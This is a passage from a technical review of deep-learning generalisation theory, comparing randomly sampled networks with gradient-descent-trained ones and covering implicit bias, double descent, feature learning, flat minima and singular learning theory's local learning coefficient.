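The third step makes the walk less likely to accept moves into common regions and more likely to accept moves into rare ones. Suppose there were only two groups of settings, one of 1,000 and one of a single setting, and each step proposed a setting at random. A walk that accepted every proposal would spend about a thousandth of its time at the single setting. With the correct counts in the formula, the walk accepts every proposal to enter the small group but only one in 1,000 proposals to leave it, so it spends half its time in each group. If the estimate for a group is too low, the walk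 goes there too often, and each visit raises the estimate. The corrections get smaller as f approaches 1, and Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln f reached 2^(−17).

Each step of the walk requires evaluating the full training and test sets, so the researchers considered only networks with at most five training errors and a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracies that included the peak. Several walkers covered overlapping parts of this range and occasionally swapped positions. Even so, the largest run took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps for each walker.

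Among networks with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy fell so steeply on both sides of its peak that a random draw would almost certainly land close to the peak. Pakman and colleagues therefore used the test accuracy at that peak as the score for random sampling. They trained the comparison networks with BinaryConnect, a method that adjusts real-valued weights but uses only their signs to compute the output.

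### What more data changes

The table gives results for the base network, with gradient descent using the full training set at each step. The error ratio is the error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
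| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy gap between randomly sampled and trained networks narrows, in percentage points, as the training data grow. With 30 MNIST examples, random sampling achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, and with 600 it achieved 83%. The architecture and the examples therefore account for most of the success of a typical network that fits the data.

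But a gap in percentage points must eventually shrink if both methods approach 100% accuracy, even if one always makes twice as many errors as the other. On MNIST, random sampling's error fell proportionally more slowly than gradient descent's, so the relative advantage of training grew, whereas on Fashion-MNIST it shrank. The wider and deeper networks show the same difference between the two datasets from 30 to 600 examples.

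The results differ slightly when random sampling is compared with SGD instead of full-batch gradient descent. For the base network on MNIST, SGD reached 55.9%, 78.3% and 81.7%, so the error ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. These averages are uncertain, with a standard deviation of eight points at 300 examples. All six gaps between SGD and random sampling narrowed from 30 to 300 examples, but three widened slightly from 300 to 600. The results are consistent with training's advantage shrinking over this range, but they do not show that it would disappear with more data.

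The theory implies that the error of a random network found by guess-and-check must eventually fall as examples accumulate, if the target has enough prior probability. It sets no lower limit on the error of SGD, which may fall faster. The earlier comparison on 10,000 digits suggests that the two errors can be very close, but it covered only two classes and used an infinitely wide network for the posterior.

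Differences in training set size also don't fully explain why the earlier studies disagree. Pakman and colleagues place the work of Yang and colleagues in the high-data regime, but its training sets had only 40 to 2,500 points. With 250 MNIST images, Yang and colleagues found random sampling eight points better than SGD, while with 300 images Pakman and colleagues found it about 12 points worse. Fifty extra images can hardly explain such different results. The networks differed much more: Yang and colleagues used one with 362 real-valued weights, and Pakman and colleagues used one with 75,958 binary weights. Because Yang and colleagues found a larger advantage for random sampling in narrow networks, network size seems at least as likely an explanation as the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues only doubled the width of their hidden layer, which is too small a change to test this.

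### Width and depth

To separate the effects of architecture and training, Peleg and Hein changed the architecture of a LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network (in which some connections skip layers), and compared how random and trained networks responded. Widening the networks made those trained by SGD generalise better, but had almost no effect on those found by guess-and-check or on the probability that random weights fit the data. The benefit of width must therefore come from training. Adding layers made guess-and-check networks generalise worse, while SGD networks either got worse too or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attributed the effect of depth to the architecture, but noted that deeper networks often do better when there are more data.

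Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved the opposite pattern for matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a neural network. The learner has to recover a matrix from partial information and represents it as a product of several others, with or without a nonlinear function between them. Each factor acts as a layer, and the inner dimension of the product is the width. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the width increases and better as the depth increases. To their knowledge, the width result is the first proof that guess-and-check is inferior to gradient descent in a standard model.

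A small linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first row of a two-by-two matrix is 1 and 2, the second row begins with 3, and the last entry is missing. Suppose also that the true matrix has rank one, which means that its rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry is 6. With two factors and a width of one, each entry is a product

W_ij = a_i b_j.

Any weights that fit the three known entries then give 2 × 3 / 1 = 6 for the fourth. With k hidden units and independent random weights centred on zero, each entry is a sum

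W_ij = (a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + … + a_ik b_kj) / √k.

The entries of this matrix are uncorrelated. As k grows, their joint distribution approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent. In the limit, the three known entries therefore give no information about the fourth, and guess-and-check fills it in with a random number centred on zero.

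Depth has the opposite effect because a product of many random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than the others. The product is then close to rank one, which makes an answer near 6 likely again. This happens only when the number of layers is large compared with the width.

The studies therefore disagree about how the architecture affects random sampling.

| Study | Setting | More width | More depth |
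|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | image classifiers, up to 32 examples | little change | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | binary-weight image classifiers, 30 to 600 examples | slightly better in five of six cases | mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | matrix factorisation | worse | better |

One likely reason is that the inputs differ. In an infinitely wide image classifier, the outputs on similar images are correlated, so the label of one photograph is still evidence about the labels of similar ones. In the matrix example, only low rank relates one entry to another, and great width removes the preference for low rank. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect guess-and-check to fail in wide networks generally, but it does rule out a general theorem that random sampling generalises well whatever the width. The guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues for narrow teachers also weakens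 as width increases, but it is only an upper bound on the data guess-and-check needs, so it cannot by itself show that width does harm.

### Is this simplicity bias under another name?

Pakman and colleagues doubt that the volume hypothesis explains anything by itself. They think good solutions have large volumes because of simplicity bias. As a basic explanation, they call volume "either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a network generalises well depends on data outside its training set.

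Every setting of the three-input threshold unit's weights that fits the two training examples labels 110 as 1. That label is right if the target is "at least one of the first two inputs is on" and wrong if it is exclusive or. The network, the training set and the volumes are the same in both cases, so whether good solutions take up most of the space depends on the target.

Once the target is fixed, though, measurements can refute the hypothesis, as they did for high accuracy with 16 or 30 examples. The hypothesis needs a standard for "well", such as a numerical threshold or a comparison with SGD, because 75% accuracy on MNIST is far above chance but poor for a trained network.

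The hypothesis also doesn't follow from simplicity bias alone, even for a simple target. The chaotic tanh networks were biased towards simple functions but still generalised badly, because the bias was too weak to outweigh the number of complex functions that fit the data.

Pakman and colleagues are right to treat simplicity as a more basic explanation than volume. If most weights that fit the training data generalise well, we still need to know why, and a strong simplicity bias combined with a simple target is one answer. Volume has a practical advantage, however, because researchers can measure it without defining simplicity, and they don't agree on whether a simple function is one with a short program or a smooth one.

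## What does gradient descent contribute of its own?

With 16 training images, properly initialised SGD made far fewer errors than guess-and-check, so gradient descent adds something at least sometimes. Many theorists think networks generalise mainly because gradient descent tends to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data, and those solutions have useful properties. Exact theorems for linear models and experiments on how networks train support this view. These findings contradict the sampling account only if training reaches functions with probabilities very different from P_B(f|S) when the network, the data and the distribution of starting weights are held fixed.

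### The smallest weights that fit

Take a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example with input (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, 2). With squared error, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the input to the weights:

w ← w + η(5 − w₁ − 2w₂) · (1, 2).

Starting from (0, 0), the weights can only move along the line through zero and (1, 2), so they end at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), of all the solutions. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the short general proof. When gradient descent starts from zero, the weights are always a linear combination of the training inputs, and only the minimum-norm solution has that form.

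Guess-and-check behaves differently. If both weights come from a standard Gaussian, the draws that fit have the form

(1, 2) + s(2, −1)/√5,

where s is a standard Gaussian number that the data leave free. On the new input (2, −1), gradient descent from zero always predicts 0, while guess-and-check predicts √5 · s, which is typically about 2 away from 0 in either direction.

The difference comes from the starting point. Gradient descent from Gaussian random weights never changes s, which is why linear regression matched random sampling exactly. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) credits that result to Matthews and colleagues, and *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) describes a version for networks in which only the last layer is trained. Starting at zero gives the average of all the posterior samples. If the true weights also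 came from the Gaussian, this average would have half the expected squared error of a single sample, because the truth and the sample would both scatter around the average. But people start networks from random weights, so the minimum-norm theorem doesn't contradict the sampling claim.

### The widest margin

The corresponding result for classification is harder to reconcile with sampling. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector w gives y(w·x) > 0 for every training input x with label y = ±1. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))) then has no minimum, since larger weights always reduce it further, and gradient descent lets them grow for ever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that, for any starting point and a small enough fixed learning rate,

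w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

Here t is the number of steps, and ŵ is the shortest vector with y(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 for every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ, the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient is weighted by about e^(−y(w·x)), so as the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that standard bounds then explain good generalisation, since they guarantee a low error for classifiers with a large margin.

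We can apply the theorem to the three-input threshold unit, trained on 100 and 010 with both labelled 1. With logistic loss, w₁ and w₂ grow without limit while w₃ never changes, so w₁ and w₂ each eventually become larger in magnitude than w₃. This leaves two possible labellings, one that gives 1 to every input and one that gives 0 to 001 and 1 to the rest. Each has probability 1/2, whereas guess-and-check gives the second a probability of only 1/6. The divergence from the posterior is 0.55, compared with 0.23 for the perceptron rule stopped at the first success.

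This contradicts the sampling claim, at least for very long runs, because the limiting direction is the same however much volume the other separators occupy. But gradient descent approaches that direction extremely slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen as 1/t, while for almost all data sets the distance from the limiting direction has shrunk only as 1/ln t. Increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but the distance only by about half. Most of Mingard and colleagues' runs stopped too early for much of this effect to appear. The effect may partly explain why Peleg and Hein could use further training to improve guess-and-check networks that already fitted the data.

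*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the theorem to linear networks of any depth, but showed that it fails for losses that fall off too slowly on correctly classified examples. Soudry and colleagues stress that the bias towards the maximum margin is specific to gradient descent and changes with an adaptive method such as Adam. Since networks trained with Adam also generalise, the maximum margin can't be the whole explanation.

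### Double descent and harmless noise

Textbooks used to teach that test error falls and then rises as a model gains weights. In double descent, it peaks where the model has just enough weights to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Hastie and colleagues derived an exact formula for minimum-norm regression with independent inputs of equal variance. For γ weights per training example, with both numbers large, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is

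σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and r² is the squared norm of the true weights. The table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Its last column adds the variance of the weights that the data leave free, for a random draw that fits exactly and comes from a Gaussian with the same expected squared norm as the true weights.

| Weights per example | Least squares or minimum norm | Random draw that fits |
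|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | none fits exactly |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | none fits exactly |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| 1.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

Near γ = 1, hardly any solutions are available, and the weights have to take extreme values to fit the noise. With more weights, the model can spread the same fit over more of them, so each can be smaller. Random draws also show the peak and the second descent, so double descent is not evidence for either account. It can also be avoided. In *Ridge Regularization* (2020), a well-tuned penalty on large weights gives a fairly flat curve with no peak.

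In this simple case the model does best with few weights. At γ = 10, the minimum-norm solution is not much better than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 5. Overparameterisation helps when the inputs have more structure. Hastie and colleagues found that the error can keep falling as the number of weights grows if the inputs are noisy readings of a few hidden quantities.

Benign overfitting is the more surprising case in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution does this. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Up to constants, label noise adds an error of

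σ²(k/n + n/R), where R = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

In this bound, n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions, and R is the effective number of weak directions. (The exact rule for k compares the total variance of the remaining directions with the largest variance among them.) Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1, and a million of variance 0.00001. Then k/n is 0.01 and n/R is 0.001, so fitting the noise perfectly adds a prediction error of only about 1% of the noise variance. The weak components of any two inputs overlap by only about a thousandth, so the model can use them to store each example's noise with little effect on predictions elsewhere.

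A random draw could ruin this if all the weights had the same typical size, because those on the million weak directions would together contribute as much random variation to the output as the ten strong ones contribute signal. But a draw from a much narrower Gaussian would behave almost like the minimum-norm solution. The weights therefore need to be small in the directions that the data leave free, and gradient descent is only one way to achieve that. The result also depends on which norm is minimised. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for some other norms, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

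### Large steps and noisy batches

The learning rate affects where training can end. On a loss of aθ²/2, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa each step. If the curvature a is greater than 2/η, θ overshoots zero by more each time and the run diverges. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle in a valley with a curvature above 20, however much of weight space such valleys fill. In networks trained on the full data set at each step, the largest curvature typically rises until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. According to Simon and colleagues, descent in tiny steps with an added penalty on curvature closely models such training. They list how this affects generalisation as an open problem.

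Batches add noise, and many people believe this noise is why SGD generalises. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by removing the noise. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 images in every step.

| Training method | Passes through the data | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
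| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer and with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on step length | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty comes from an approximate theory of SGD, by which a finite learning rate η makes it behave as if it were minimising

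L(θ) + (η/4) × the average of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖² over the batches B,

where L_B is the loss on one batch. The extra term is small when the weights suit every batch separately as well as the whole training set. Geiping and colleagues added it explicitly, using fixed batches. These runs still included random crops and flips of the images, but replacing them with ten fixed variants of each image gave 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same variants.

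So random batches are not necessary. Most of the original deficit came from too few steps and unstable training, and injecting noise into full-batch training did not close the gap. The change in the last row of the table still cut errors by about 30%, which suggests that the bias SGD gets from its batches is useful even though the randomness isn't. This is a second-order correction to the sampling account, much like the effects of batch size that Mingard and colleagues measured. These results don't directly support random sampling, because every run in the table followed gradients.

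### Simple patterns first

Gradient descent also learns things in a particular order. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. If F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the true label, their measure is

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

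The first term is the information the network's prediction carries about the label, and the second is the part that remains when the linear prediction is already known. On several two-class tasks, μ was nearly equal to I(F; Y) until the network did about as well as the linear classifier. In one task, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance at that point. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained 31%. Later the network learned more complex patterns, but it kept what it had in common with the linear classifier even after fitting every training example.

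A model with two weights in sequence shows one way that such an order can arise. Its output is abx, and training has to bring u = ab to a target s. If a and b start out equal, gradient descent in tiny steps gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

so the growth of u is slow while u is small, and faster for larger s. From u = 0.001, a target of 3 is half learned at time 1.3 and a target of 1 at time 3.5. With a single weight, both would be half learned at time 0.7. Simon and colleagues describe the same pattern in deep linear networks, which learn the strongest relationships in the data first, and report that small starting weights and greater depth make it more pronounced.

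Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics of SGD play a crucial part in generalisation. Their experiments clearly show that SGD learns simple functions before more complex ones, but the sampling account is compatible with this order. Most random settings of the weights that get 70% of the training examples right would probably compute simple functions, and requiring higher accuracy would bring in more complex ones. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to compare networks halfway through training with randomly sampled networks that have the same training accuracy.

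### Learning features

A network's features are the quantities that its hidden layers compute from an input. Ordinary training changes these features, but fixed-kernel approximations such as the neural tangent kernel leave out this change. Its size depends partly on the scale of the output, because tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data when the output is multiplied by a large constant. Simon and colleagues show this with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate one with three. The weights into the hidden units turn towards the three directions that matter when the multiplier is small, but barely move when it is large, although the loss still falls.

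Researchers dispute how much feature learning contributes to generalisation. Simon and colleagues call it essential for most tasks. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that researchers have mostly measured how far the features change, which is a poor guide to whether the change helps. They instead subtract the trained network's error from the error of its starting kernel. On staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term builds on the one before it, the networks beat their kernels by orders of magnitude from about 1,000 examples onwards. On CIFAR-10, networks and kernels did about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples.

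They also trained networks on shuffled labels. On CIFAR-10, the kernel changed in about the same way with shuffled labels as with true ones. On staircase functions it changed more with true labels, but multiplying the output by 100 removed this difference and left the generalisation error largely unchanged. A large change in features therefore doesn't show that the new features are good. This is a criticism of using the amount of change as a measure of feature learning. The staircase results still show that on some tasks a network does far better than its starting features allow. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) likewise finds that learned features generalise better than fixed ones in some settings and worse in others.

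These findings don't by themselves contradict the sampling claim, because random weights that fit the data can also have useful features. But they are relevant to the comparison by Mingard and colleagues, whose Gaussian process has fixed features. If digits resemble CIFAR-10 in this respect, fixed features may have been good enough for 10,000 images but could fail with more.

Staircases raise a harder problem for the account. Göring and colleagues cite a theorem by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz on SGD training of two-layer networks. In the setting they studied, SGD can learn a function of a few variables only if the function has a staircase structure, and this structure is nearly sufficient. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no simpler term for SGD to learn first. Guess-and-check doesn't need one, because its chance of finding a function depends only on how much of weight space computes that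 function. Where SGD fails for lack of a simpler term, the two methods should give different functions, and no correction for batch size or learning rate would remove the difference.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to build results like these into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with physics. It would describe training from first principles and predict summary statistics, such as the test loss or the largest curvature, without tracking individual weights. They base their optimism on solvable models, the simpler behaviour of infinitely large networks, regularities such as the edge of stability, a growing understanding of training settings, and similarities between networks trained in different ways. One practical result is a scaling rule that lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one.

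Simon and colleagues think the idea of a bias towards simple functions captures something important, but that explaining how the bias arises requires a close study of training. One of their open questions is whether deep learning minimises some precise measure of complexity. One candidate, from the sampling account, is ln(1/P(f)), which training would keep low without strictly minimising it. Another, from maximum-margin theorems, is based on the size of the weights relative to the margin.

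*Quick Paper Review*, an online response, finds a stronger case for some theory than for a broad or useful one. It sees little practical benefit so far apart from the scaling rules, which engineers could also have found by experiment or with toy models. It adds that the programme does not try to uncover the algorithm any particular network has learned. This matters for predicting the internal structure of trained agents, because an accurate forecast of the loss would not reveal whether an agent plans.

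A commenter on the review argued instead that sophisticated theories of training have struggled to explain the largest models because we lack a theory of data. The reviewer replied that generalisation must also depend on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues had already argued that both kinds of theory are needed, which seems right. The random-label experiment shows that the data matter, and the staircase functions show that two learners given the same data can differ by orders of magnitude.

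## What does the volume around a trained solution tell us?

The sampling account predicts which functions training finds from their shares of weight space, but nobody can measure those shares directly in a large network. Researchers can measure how far a trained network's weights can move before it performs worse, which indicates the volume around that solution. This local volume is only part of the function's total share, because weights far away can produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their weights can move the weights a long way without changing the function.

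### Flat minima and rescaled weights

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks generalise better when training ends at a flat minimum, a large connected region of weight space where the error hardly changes. One can write down the weights in such a region with fewer digits, so the solution takes less information to describe.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the usual measures of flatness without changing the network's function. For a single hidden unit with positive incoming weight a, positive outgoing weight b and loss (ab − 1)², the largest curvature is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. The two networks compute the same function, so they generalise identically. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, rescaling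 can make the largest curvature of almost any minimum arbitrarily large.

Measuring flatness by volume instead of curvature does not help, because it makes all minima of such networks equally flat. For example, the weights with (ab − 1)² < ε form a strip around the curve b = 1/a. The strip gets thinner as a grows, but its area is infinite.

The objection does not affect the prior probability P(f), because the random draw of the weights gives the far ends of the strip very little probability, and all the rescaled versions count towards the same function. But the objection does mean the curvature at one setting of the weights cannot by itself explain generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also reports artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

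### How fast the volume shrinks

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory avoids the rescaling problem by measuring how fast the region of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss tolerance ε decreases. Suppose there is one weight w and the loss is either w² or w⁴. The loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2) in the first case and |w| < ε^(1/4) in the second, so the nearly optimal weights fill intervals of length 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4).

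| Tolerance ε | Length for w² | Length for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient λ of a minimum as the exponent in

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, c is a constant and m is a whole number, often 1. The coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Each halving of the tolerance adds λ bits to the information needed to specify the region. If the loss rises quadratically in all d weights, λ is d/2, and a weight that makes no difference adds nothing. One can therefore think of λ as roughly half the number of weights that matter.

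Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, which answers the objection about rescaling. In the example with two weights, λ is 1/2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1, because the loss rises quadratically across the curve and is constant along it. Rescaling changes only the constant c, but c can matter a lot at ordinary tolerances. For example, the loss 10⁸w⁴ has a lower λ than w², yet its region of nearly optimal weights is smaller when ε is above 10⁻⁸.

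### When more data favours a more complex solution

The coefficient also determines where the Bayesian posterior over weights concentrates. With n training examples, average loss L_n(w) and prior density φ(w), the free energy of a region of weight space is

F = −ln ∫ e^(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over the region. A region with a lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. Under guess-and-check, the free energy of the whole weight space is ln(1/P(S)), the quantity in the PAC-Bayes bound.

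Weights whose loss exceeds the region's minimum L by much more than 1/n contribute little to the integral. The volume within 1/n of the minimum is about n^(−λ), so the integral is roughly e^(−nL) n^(−λ), and

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The first term grows faster with n, so the solution with the lower loss is always favoured once there are enough examples. With few examples, a solution with a higher loss can be favoured if its λ is low enough.

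Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. Each input has a weight vector in the plane, and in many solutions these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon represents five of the inputs and has L = 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon represents all six and has a lower L of 0.04819, but it fixes three more weights, which raises λ to 8.5. The table gives nL + λ ln n for each.

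| Training examples | Pentagon | Hexagon | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 | pentagon, by about 130 to 1 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 | neither |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | hexagon, by about 27,000 to 1 |

Chen and colleagues used a fuller formula, with an extra constant for each region, and predicted the switch at about 600 examples. When they sampled the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700.

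*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the expected error of Bayesian prediction is about λ/n for large n, if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Here n is the number of training examples, and the error is the KL divergence from the truth. For a model with a million weights that all matter, λ is 500,000, so an error of 0.01 takes 50 million examples. If λ is only 1,000, the same error takes 100,000 examples. Overparameterised models can therefore generalise well if λ is small.

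### How reliable are estimates of the coefficient?

Exact values of λ are available for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, Lau and colleagues perturb the trained weights w* and measure how much the loss rises. They sample weights from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where β = 1/ln n and γ sets how strongly the samples stay close to w*. The estimate is then

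λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)).

Without the γ term, the average rise is 1/(2nβ) for the loss w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4. In practice, the samples come from Langevin dynamics with small batches of data.

The estimates matched theory well in deep linear networks (several layers but no nonlinear operations) with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to zero. Nobody knows the true coefficients of that network, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing similar runs.

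Hitchcock and Hoogland set a harder test in *From Global to Local*. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates for linear networks with the lowest coefficient among all optimal weights, whereas the new benchmark uses the exact coefficient at each set of weights tested. Plain Langevin sampling was accurate at typical optimal weights but gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones, where λ is smallest. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of settings and ranked solutions more reliably, though they overestimated λ at typical weights. On a small language model, plain sampling with too large a step could give plausible but wrong values without warning, while one of the adaptive samplers failed obviously. The usual proofs that such samplers converge do not cover these networks, so there is still no theoretical explanation for the samplers'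 success at measuring local geometry.

There are fewer ways to check the estimates in nonlinear networks. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates of λ, which is always positive, at some highly degenerate solutions, though the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes trying many sampler settings until the runs look healthy, and leaves open how robust this procedure is. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) recommends comparing estimates with values from theory. Meanwhile, researchers are using the coefficient in more settings. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), for example, adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning.

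### Measuring the volume itself

Another method estimates the local volume directly by moving away from the trained weights in random directions and recording the distance r at which the network gets noticeably worse. For a network with d weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% larger contributes about 10^4,321 times as much, so rare directions account for nearly the whole volume, and random sampling usually misses them.

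Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reduced this problem by sampling flatter directions more often. They also weighted the volume by the distribution of starting weights, which keeps it finite. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that random weights would give nearly the same outputs as the trained model. The exponent works out to almost 12 decimal digits for each weight, more than a 32-bit number can hold. Either the estimate is still far too low, or training has moved many weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose do not know how accurate their estimates are, but the errors almost always make them too low.

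The comparisons are more informative than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose found that an image network deliberately trained to do badly on held-out images had a smaller local volume than a normal one. The difference appeared even when they measured volume on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. For Pythia, the volume shrank with the tolerance at about the rate expected if every weight mattered, which would make λ equal to d/2. In practice, estimates of the local learning coefficient are lower than this. They suspect the discrepancy arises because they measured changes in the outputs instead of the loss, or because of the weighting.

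Fan, Sandlund and Ko found a clear exception to the rule that flatter solutions generalise better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, they trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the volume around each solution using the loss on a small training set. When that set was 60 MNIST images, the network trained on only those images had a much larger volume than one trained on all 60,000, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7%. Something like this is expected from the free energy formula, since more data can favour a solution that fits better but occupies less volume, as with the hexagon. The result also fits the idea that training tends to end in regions of large volume, because training on 60 images did not find the smaller regions that generalise better.

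When only the training method changed, larger volumes were associated with higher accuracy. Adding correctly labelled images to the training set reduced the volume, and adding mislabelled ones reduced it more. A small volume can therefore mean that a network has learned more about the task or that it has memorised errors.

The link between training and volume also had exceptions. On a spiral of points and on modular arithmetic, training sometimes ended at solutions with less volume than those found with more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may have more total volume than a few large ones, but their method cannot test this because it measures one region at a time. In modular arithmetic, the volume also shrank steadily during grokking, while test accuracy rose. This seems to conflict with the view of grokking as a slow relaxation into the larger part of weight space,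 but both could be true if the solutions that generalise each have a small volume and there are very many of them.

### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's reply

Joar Skalse, who worked on the comparison of SGD with the posterior on handwritten digits, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. He argued that a learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over weights and its parameter-function map, and that the theory's general theorems leave both unspecified. He added that these theorems describe the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already explains good generalisation. He accepted the theory's treatment of training as Bayesian, since he thinks gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling.

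Skalse's example was a polynomial of degree four whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five weights. He claimed that, of the functions through the point (1, 1), x⁴ has a lower λ than the constant 1. This seems to be a mistake. Each function fixes five coefficients, and each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 for both. But a model with a single weight makes his point:

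f(x) = w² + (1 − w²)x⁴.

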